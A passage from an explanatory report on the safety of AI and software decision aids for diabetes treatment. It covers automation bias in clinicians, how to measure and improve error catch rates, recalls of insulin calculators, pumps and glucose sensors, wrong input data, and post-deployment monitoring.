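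A 2026 study, *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested something closer to a dosing decision. Physicians treated simulated patients with an effective drug after an AI system had wrongly labelled some of them as highly sensitive to it. Most physicians gave the labelled patients more doses and judged that the drug worked better in them. The effect did not depend on whether physicians liked AI or thought the system reliable, although the researchers had expected it to be strongest in those who did.

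A wrong label can look correct if it affects which patients get treated. Suppose 70% of patients recover with a drug and 30% without it, whatever their label. If doctors treat 80% of the labelled patients and 50% of the others, 62% of the labelled group will recover, compared with 50% of the rest. A doctor who compares the two groups will think the label was right, although the drug worked equally well in both. This mistake is easy to make in diabetes because almost any added drug lowers HbA1c, so even a poor ranking will usually seem to have worked.

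Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used a recent model to help with diagnosis showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. Fluent, confident prose might make a bad recommendation more persuasive than a bare number would. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

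The review's clearest estimate of the effect comes from an older study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 scans with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

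Part of that fall may come from losing helpful advice, because the comparison is with scans that had a correct suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that compared accuracy with a baseline instead. Wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline, so the advice itself did harm. Correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision "by a factor of ten", though this probably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

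None of these results measures how often doctors would miss a wrong insulin dose. Large dosing errors should be easier to spot than errors in interpreting a mammogram, because a doctor can compare the recommended dose with yesterday's dose and glucose readings. A modest overdose may be harder to recognise, because two competent doctors could disagree about the right dose by several units.

### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

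A high acceptance rate, such as the 98.9% in the iNCDSS trial, can result from good advice or careless review. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are harmful. A careful doctor rejects those 20, while a careless doctor rejects 20 at random. Both accept 98% of the recommendations, but the careful doctor accepts no harmful ones, while the careless doctor accepts an average of 19.6.

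A more useful measure is the catch rate:

catch rate = harmful recommendations rejected ÷ all harmful recommendations

Hospitals can seldom use ordinary records to calculate what share of harmful recommendations clinicians catch, because nobody knows how many of the accepted recommendations were harmful. For example, a patient whose glucose falls to 50 mg/dL may have had too much insulin or may have skipped lunch.

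Researchers can measure how often doctors catch wrong recommendations by planting known errors, but they need many of them. If doctors catch 10 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 27% to 73%. About 100 errors would narrow this range to roughly 40% to 60%. A simulated ward is better for this test than a real one, where a planted wrong insulin dose might reach a patient. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a possible model, in which 38 intensive care physicians, half of them senior, took part in sessions of about an hour in a physical simulation. A similar study of insulin with 38 doctors and three planted errors per session would produce 114 tests, although repeated tests of the same doctor provide less information than the same number of tests of different doctors.

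### How many harmful recommendations get through

The number of harmful recommendations that reach patients depends on how often the software is wrong and how often the reviewer notices:

harmful recommendations reaching patients = recommendations × share harmful × (1 − catch rate)

If 2% of 1,000 recommendations are harmful, a reviewer who catches half of the harmful ones lets 10 through. The table assumes that doctors reviewing treatment advice would resist wrong suggestions as often as the radiologists did. The real rates could be better or worse.

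| Reviewer | Catch rate | Harmful recommendations let through, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Catches half | 50% | 10 |
| As very experienced radiologists | 45.5% | 11 |
| As moderately experienced radiologists | 24.8% | 15 |
| As inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% | 16 |

The less experienced clinicians who would gain most from the software may also be the least able to check it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of published studies, notes that non-specialists and resident doctors may benefit from AI help while also being more likely to accept its output uncritically.

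A heavier workload can do even more damage, because it raises the number of errors and lowers the chance of catching each one. Suppose a doctor has two hours a day to review doses. With 40 recommendations, the doctor has three minutes for each and catches half of the harmful ones. With 120, the doctor has one minute for each and catches 20%. If 2% of recommendations are harmful, tripling the workload raises the average number of harmful ones reaching patients from 0.4 to 1.9 a day, nearly a fivefold increase. These catch rates are invented, but time pressure is among the factors the review links to accepting wrong suggestions.

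Better software helps less than expected if doctors relax as errors become rarer. Suppose the share of harmful recommendations fell from 2% to 1%. If doctors still caught half of them, the number getting through per 1,000 recommendations would fall from 10 to 5. If the catch rate dropped to 20%, 8 would get through, and most of the gain would disappear. The same review cites interviews and similar evidence from intensive care suggesting that clinicians can become worse at noticing errors as more of the work is automated, but it found that nobody had followed clinicians over time to measure the loss of skill.

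For a similar reason, a second review is less valuable than it seems. If a pharmacist caught half of the 10 errors the doctor missed, only 5 would reach patients. But a pharmacist who sees the same screen and knows that a doctor has already approved the dose may well miss the same errors.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Explanations are the most popular remedy, and the FDA's exemption depends on them, but the evidence for them is disappointing. In the antidepressant experiment, the wrong recommendations that did the most damage came with an easily understood explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. "Dose raised because fasting glucose was 190 mg/dL" can sound convincing even if the reading came from another patient. An explanation is most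 useful when it gives the doctor something to check quickly. The same article notes that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, so showing the reading's date and time might help more than a sophisticated explanation of the algorithm.

The results of *Doctors vs. Algorithms* are a reason not to expect much from training doctors about automation bias, even though such training is cheap. If doctors who distrusted the system were influenced as much as those who trusted it, a lecture encouraging distrust may change little. The July 2026 amendments relaxed the AI Act's general training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure their staff's understanding of AI, but now they must take measures to support it.

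Displaying uncertainty makes most sense for drug choice. One class was better than the others by a clinically important margin in less than a quarter of the Exeter team's records, so an accurate display would often show two or three classes as equally good. The doctor would then have to decide on other grounds, such as side effects or cost. For insulin, a range of 8 to 12 units would show the doctor that the right dose was uncertain. But if somebody has entered a weight of 170 kg instead of 70 kg, the program may produce a narrow range around a dangerous dose. No trial appears to have shown that displaying uncertainty helps doctors catch wrong recommendations for diabetes treatment.

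Dose limits do not depend on anyone's attention. A program that blocks any increase of more than 50% over the previous day would stop 100 units for a patient who had been taking 10. But it would allow 14 units for the same patient, even if an infection had cleared and the right dose was now 8. It would also block some correct doses, such as a large increase for a patient who has just started steroids, so doctors would need a way to override it. The case for limits is based on how they work, not on a trial that compared wards with and without them, but it is strong for gross errors, which are also the errors most likely to kill.

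Another option is to make doctors enter their own dose before they see the software's. The software's number cannot influence the doctor's first judgement, and any large disagreement prompts a second look. This addresses the cause of automation bias more directly than an explanation does, but it takes time. At two minutes each, working out 1,000 doses would take more than 33 hours, which removes much of the reason for having the software. A hospital could require it for a random tenth of recommendations and for every large dose change. The random sample would also show whether doctors' doses were drifting away from the software's. No diabetes trial appears to have tested this.

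Indirect evidence supports having specialists review unusual cases. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, though they still accepted more than half of them. In diabetes, doctors resisted the Swiss model's advice to stop insulin, but they were judging selected cases as an exercise and probably checked more carefully than they would in a busy clinic.

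The benefit depends on how well the software identifies the cases that need an endocrinologist. Suppose it sends the endocrinologist 100 of the 1,000 recommendations because the patient has kidney failure, takes steroids or has missing data. Suppose also that these include 12 of the 20 harmful ones. If the endocrinologist catches 9 of the 12 and the ward doctor catches 4 of the other 8, then 7 get through instead of 10. But if the flagged cases contain no more errors than the rest, the endocrinologist will see only 2 harmful recommendations, and the benefit almost disappears.

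Dose limits and specialist review work well together because limits catch extreme doses in any patient, while specialists can catch doses that look ordinary but are wrong for an unusual patient. Neither would catch a modest error in a typical patient, but such errors usually do less harm, and the doctor has a chance to correct them after the next glucose reading.

### The danger of rejecting good advice

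Doctors can also trust software too little. People often stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it performs better than they do, a tendency called algorithm aversion. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, a randomised trial, cites an experiment in which people were less likely to trust an AI's predictions after seeing it make an error, although it had significantly outperformed humans. It also cites a study in which people judged AI errors in medicine and law more harshly than human errors.

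Rejecting correct advice can harm patients. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* found that emergency medicine specialists' performance in detecting collapsed lungs on scans improved by 42.6 points in subtle cases when they had AI help. Specialists who ignored the software would have lost that improvement. In diabetes, some of the Beilinson Hospital doctors who left both recommended drug classes out of their discharge letters probably missed a chance to protect a patient's heart or kidneys.

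Remedies for automation bias can lead clinicians to reject more sound recommendations. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are harmful. The reviewer catches 10 of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 sound ones, or 49. After a warning about automation bias, the same reviewer catches 15 harmful ones but rejects 10% of the sound ones, or 98. The reviewer now stops 5 more harmful recommendations but loses 49 more sound ones. This is worthwhile only if a harmful recommendation does at least about ten times as much damage as the loss of a sound one.

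Extra caution about a tool's recommendations would often be justified for insulin. A doctor who rejects a sound dose will usually choose another reasonable one, and the patient may have slightly high glucose for a day, whereas an overdose can cause a seizure. Extra caution is harder to justify when a tool suggests an SGLT2 inhibitor for someone with heart failure, because rejecting that advice could leave the patient without the drug for years.

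## Recalls, reported faults and wrong input data

A doctor can carefully review an insulin dose and still approve a dangerous one if the glucose reading behind it is wrong or came from another patient. Recall notices describe many such faults in diabetes products already in use. Most of these products use fixed formulas rather than models trained on patient records. Systems that use trained models could still have the same faults, because most of the faults arose while software was collecting, storing or displaying data, which every recommender has to do.

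In the United States, a recall often means that the maker corrects a product while people keep using it. Class I, the most serious category, covers faults that could cause serious injury or death. Class II covers faults that are likely to cause only temporary harm or that have a remote chance of causing serious harm.

### Insulin calculators that received the wrong number

An insulin calculator suggests how much fast-acting insulin to take for a meal or a high glucose reading. The usual formula is:

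dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity factor − active insulin

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. Active insulin is the part of earlier doses that is still working. Subtracting it from a new dose stops people from correcting the same high reading twice.

Roche's phone app Accu-Chek Connect included a calculator of this kind. In March 2017, Roche Diabetes Care warned users in *Important information on the Accu-Chek® Connect diabetes management app* (2017) that a bug could reset active insulin to 0.0 without notice. Suppose a woman's glucose is 200 mg/dL, her target is 110, each unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 45, and she has 1.5 units still active. She needs 2 units in total, so the app should advise another 0.5. After the reset, it would advise another 2, and the combined 3.5 units would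 be enough to lower her glucose to just over 40 mg/dL. Roche asked users to stop using the calculator until a corrected version was available. Its letter gives no number of injuries.

The app had other faults that could corrupt the data. One iPhone version could reuse a glucose reading more than ten minutes old, according to the Australian regulator TGA's notice *Accu-Chek Connect Diabetes Management app*. Another bug meant that changing the phone's region setting could change the app's unit of measurement, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall AccuChek Connect Diabetes Management App* (2018).

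The earliest recall, of Roche's Accu-Chek Connect diabetes app, began in October 2014 because turning the phone sideways during a calculation could produce wrong advice. Comstock's *Roche gets FDA clearance, brief recall for diabetes management app* reports that Roche found the fault in internal testing. ICIJ's *Recall of ACCUCHEK Connect Diabetes Management App*, an entry in a database run by investigative journalists, lists only 644 downloads and 113 activations of the calculator by then. Muoio's *Roche’s Accu-Chek diabetes management app receives its fifth FDA recall* counts five Class II recalls of the app by February 2018, all involving the calculator.

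The phone apps for the Omnipod 5, Insulet's automated insulin pump system, had three faults in how they read typed numbers. The FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* describes the most serious, which affected the Android app in 2023. If a user typed a dose below 1 unit without a leading zero, the app could ignore the decimal point. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) covers an iPhone app fault triggered by a phone setting, and a second 2025 FDA record with the same title covers a fault triggered by the phone's magnifying feature.

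| Recall | What the user did | Example of the error | Harm reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, November 2023 | Left out the zero before the decimal point | .2 units became 2, and .20 could become 20 | 2 injuries, no deaths |
| iPhone, May 2025 | Set the phone to use a comma as the decimal separator | 0.1 units became 1 | No figure given |
| iPhone, September 2025 | Held down a field to magnify it while typing one digit | 3 units could become 33 | No figure given |

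Doses below 1 unit are most common in small children. If one unit lowers a child's glucose by 150 mg/dL, 0.2 units lowers it by 30 mg/dL and 2 units would lower it by 300 mg/dL. The Android app displayed the wrong dose and asked the user to confirm it, so catching the error depended on a parent or patient noticing. Users could trigger the fault while changing the calculator's suggestion, so overriding a correct recommendation could cause an overdose. The fix Insulet released on 7 December 2023 was a far stronger remedy than a letter asking people to take care, because after 20 December the app would not work until the user installed it.

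A hospital program trained on a million records would have the same problem if doctors typed their dose changes into a faulty input box. Developers could prevent most of the harm by requiring a second confirmation when the typed dose differs from the suggested one by a factor of five or more.

### When an update raises the doses

EndoTool IV is closer to the hospital systems tested in Shanghai, since nurses and doctors use it to set insulin doses. In May 2019 its maker, Monarch Medical Technologies, told hospitals that some of the software's dose calculations were too high. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Monarch Medical Technologies EndoTool IV* (2019) lists the cause as "software change control", meaning how the company managed changes to its program. Monarch sent hospitals a tip card reminding staff to use clinical judgement, which is a weak safeguard given how often clinicians accept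 wrong advice. The FDA's record gives no count of patients harmed.

In an earlier fault, in 2010, EndoTool did not always sound an alert when a patient's next glucose test was due, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall EndoTool Drug Dose Calculator* (2010). Letting nurses reject wrong recommendations does not protect patients from this kind of fault, because no recommendation appears.

Updates pose a greater risk for learned systems than for software that follows a fixed formula. An engineer can use the formula to work out the right dose by hand and prove that the software is wrong, but iNCDSS, the program in the main randomised trial, has no such formula. Retraining it on newer records could change thousands of doses slightly, and nobody could tell from the doses alone which changes were improvements. One safeguard is to run every new version on a fixed set of past cases, including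 patients with kidney failure and patients on steroids, and have specialists review each large change before release.

### Wrong glucose readings

Software that works correctly will still give bad advice if the sensor is wrong. On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low glucose readings. The company traced the fault to one production line, which had made about 3 million sensors for the United States. By then it had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, all in other countries. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. Abbott describes the events as "potentially associated" with the fault, so the reports do not establish that the sensors caused every one.

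A falsely low reading can lead people to eat sugar they do not need or to skip insulin. If a man's morning glucose is 190 mg/dL but his sensor reads 75, the simple titration rule that RL-DITR's developers used for comparison would cut his long-acting insulin by 2 units instead of adding 6. If the sensor stayed wrong, the rule would cut the dose again at each review while his real glucose climbed, which in type 1 diabetes could lead to ketoacidosis. A program trained to copy doctors would probably make the same cuts, because doctors lower the dose when such a reading is correct.

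Abbott has also recalled Libre 3 sensors for the opposite error, falsely high readings, as the FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* describes. If a sensor reads 190 when the true value is 90, the same rule adds 6 units to a dose that was already right. A finger-prick test before any large dose change would reveal either error, and the software could require one.

Missing or delayed glucose readings can also make insulin pumps dose incorrectly. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes software that wrongly filled in the glucose trend across a gap in the sensor data, which could make the pump deliver too much or too little insulin. Only 63 pumps had this software. In March 2026 Beta Bionics corrected a fault in its iLet pump. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026), delayed sensor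 readings could make the iLet switch to a mode in which it no longer corrected high glucose or suspended insulin for low glucose. A learned recommender also needs a rule for missing readings, and the safest rule is often to give no dose and request a new reading.

In hospital, an accurate reading can end up in another patient's record. In July 2026, Nova Biomedical (2026) began correcting its StatStrip hospital glucose meter because the previous patient's details could stay on the screen after a nurse scanned the next patient's barcode. If the nurse accepted those details, the result was saved to the wrong patient's record. Nova had received 24 reports of the problem by early August, according to the hospital memo *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (Ohio State Labs, 2026). At the end of October, hospitals were still waiting for the software update, and the FDA was advising them to use another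 meter if they had one (Newsroom America, *FDA*, 2026).

If a man's glucose reading of 320 mg/dL goes into the record of a woman whose glucose is 95, a dosing program will recommend extra insulin for her. The dose is correct for a reading of 320, so a doctor who checks it against her record won't see the error. The program could catch the error by comparing each reading with the patient's last one and prompting a repeat test after an implausible jump.

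An earlier StatStrip fault could also affect software trained on hospital records. In late 2024 Nova told hospitals that meters might have sent wrong glucose results to the record if a nurse opened the screen for past results during a transfer. Nova added that hospitals probably could not identify or correct the wrong results already stored, according to the FDA's *Glucose and Glucose/Ketone Meter Correction*. No injuries were reported. Scattered errors would mainly make a dosing model trained on those records less precise, but errors concentrated on one ward could cause it to learn a false pattern.

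### Three errors in the record and the checks that would stop them

Drug-choice tools depend less on glucose sensors than on diagnoses and laboratory results that may be months or years old. The three patients here are invented.

A slim woman of 45 is recorded as having type 2 diabetes because her doctor assumed it from her age. She has a slowly developing form of type 1, and her pancreas now makes very little insulin. Her HbA1c is 85 mmol/mol on metformin, and a tool designed for type 2 recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor. The drug lowers her blood glucose without replacing the insulin she lacks, and when a stomach bug keeps her from eating, she develops ketoacidosis. Her meter reads only 170 mg/dL, so she sees no reason to go to hospital.

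The tool cannot detect the mistake because it treats the recorded type of diabetes as correct. Before recommending an SGLT2 inhibitor, it should check for signs that conflict with that type, such as a slim build, an early need for insulin or previous ketoacidosis. If it finds any, it should withhold the recommendation until the patient has had a C-peptide test, which shows how much insulin the pancreas makes, and a test for the antibodies typical of type 1. iDiabetesPlus, the fuller version of the Scottish software, already includes tests to confirm the type for some patients. More training data of the usual kind might not help, because a patient who developed ketoacidosis would probably stop the drug, and the Exeter researchers used data only from people who were still taking theirs when they had the later blood test.

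In the second case, a 74-year-old man takes a full dose of metformin. His last kidney test, 14 months ago, showed a filtration rate of 48 mL/min, but his heart failure has worsened since then and the rate is now 27. The Singapore safety rules described earlier would stop metformin below 30, but they allow it when applied to the old result, so the doctor sees a recommendation that has passed a kidney check. Metformin can then build up in his blood and, rarely, cause a dangerous excess of lactic acid.

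An expiry date on each kidney result would stop this. Results should expire sooner for patients close to a threshold. A patient at 34 mL/min who loses 5 mL/min a year will fall below 30 in under ten months, while a patient at 80 losing function at the same rate would take ten years. A result should also expire immediately after a hospital admission or a bout of vomiting, since kidney function can drop within days.

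HbA1c in the wrong unit is the easiest error to stop. The conversion is:

HbA1c in mmol/mol = 10.93 × (HbA1c in % − 2.15)

An HbA1c result of 10.5% is equivalent to 91 mmol/mol, which is very high. If someone enters 10.5 in a field for mmol/mol, the value is too low to be believable. Some programs replace an out-of-range value with the nearest one they accept. If the lowest accepted value is 53, this patient appears to be close to target, and the software may advise no change in treatment.

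The software should reject a value in the wrong unit before using it. A range check works well for HbA1c because realistic percentages run from about 4 to 18 and realistic values in mmol/mol start at about 20, so a mix-up nearly always gives an impossible number. Range checks are less reliable for glucose because a reading of 25 could be a dangerous high in mmol/L or a life-threatening low in mg/dL. The software therefore has to store the unit with every glucose value. An app that changes units when the phone's region changes would defeat a range check.

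### What incident reports miss

The FDA receives more than 2 million reports a year of deaths, injuries and malfunctions allegedly linked to medical devices, according to Healthcare Brew's *Recall Roundup January 2026* (2026). The reports are useful for detecting faults but of little use for estimating how often a fault harms people, because they rarely include the number of people who used the faulty function.

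Download counts are a poor substitute for user counts when calculating injury rates. Insulet's iPhone app had 122,823 downloads at the time of the May 2025 recall but about 80,000 active users. The gap was proportionally wider in the first Accu-Chek Connect recall, for which ICIJ lists 644 downloads and 113 activations of the calculator. If each activation was a different user, dividing injuries by downloads would have understated the injury rate among users by a factor of nearly six.

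Many events also go unreported. A parent who treats a child's low glucose with juice may never learn that the app misread a decimal point, so the two injuries in the Android recall are a minimum. Even when users complain, their complaints seldom become official reports. Another Omnipod 5 fault led to 2,168 complaints among 7,838 affected users but only nine reports to the FDA, according to RecallCheck's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System*. This does not prove that Insulet broke the rules, since the fault mainly delayed treatment and caused no reported serious injuries.

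A poor choice of drug is even less likely to appear there. If a tool steers a man away from an SGLT2 inhibitor and he has a heart attack two years later, his doctor will blame his age, his smoking or his diabetes. NICE's figures imply 8 to 16 extra events over three years among 1,000 such patients. That increase would be hard to detect, because the total would typically vary by about 10 in either direction by chance. A health service could therefore cause all of the extra events without seeing an unusual number or any single case that someone would think to report.

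### Monitoring that would reveal the harm

The basic requirement is a log of every recommendation, with the software version, the data it used and what the clinician then prescribed. This supplies the missing total number of recommendations, which is needed to calculate how often faults occur. The health service would link the log to later blood tests, hospital admissions, ambulance calls for hypoglycaemia and deaths, and would keep following patients who stopped the drug.

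Counting cases may be enough to detect an increase in a rare and recognisable harm such as ketoacidosis. If the expected rate on SGLT2 inhibitors is 1 in 1,000, the top of NICE's range, and 10,000 people start one on the software's advice, the service should expect about 10 cases. The probability of seeing 20 or more by chance is below 1%, so a count that high would justify an immediate investigation. A practice with 100 such patients would most likely see no cases whether or not the tool was safe. Staff should also review each case within days to check whether the record listed the wrong type of diabetes.

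Detecting extra heart attacks requires a comparison group, because many would happen without the tool. A health service could introduce the tool in randomly chosen clinics first and compare them with clinics still waiting for it. By the same sample-size formula as for insulin dosing, each group would need about 6,000 patients followed for three years to detect 16 extra heart attacks per 1,000, and about 26,000 to detect 8. Both figures would rise once the calculation allowed for similarities between patients at the same clinic. Only a large regional or national service could run this comparison.

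Other checks give results sooner. Analysts can compare predicted with measured HbA1c for each drug and ethnic group, as the Exeter team did for its older two-drug tool. They can repeat this every year and whenever a new drug enters common use. They can also track the age of the kidney results the software uses, the number of impossible HbA1c values and the share of patients whose recorded diabetes type conflicts with their history. A sudden change in these measures after a laboratory or meter update would suggest a data fault, possibly before it had harmed anyone. Specialists should also re-examine a random sample of the recommendations that clinicians accepted, because reviewing only the rejected ones would miss errors that nobody noticed.
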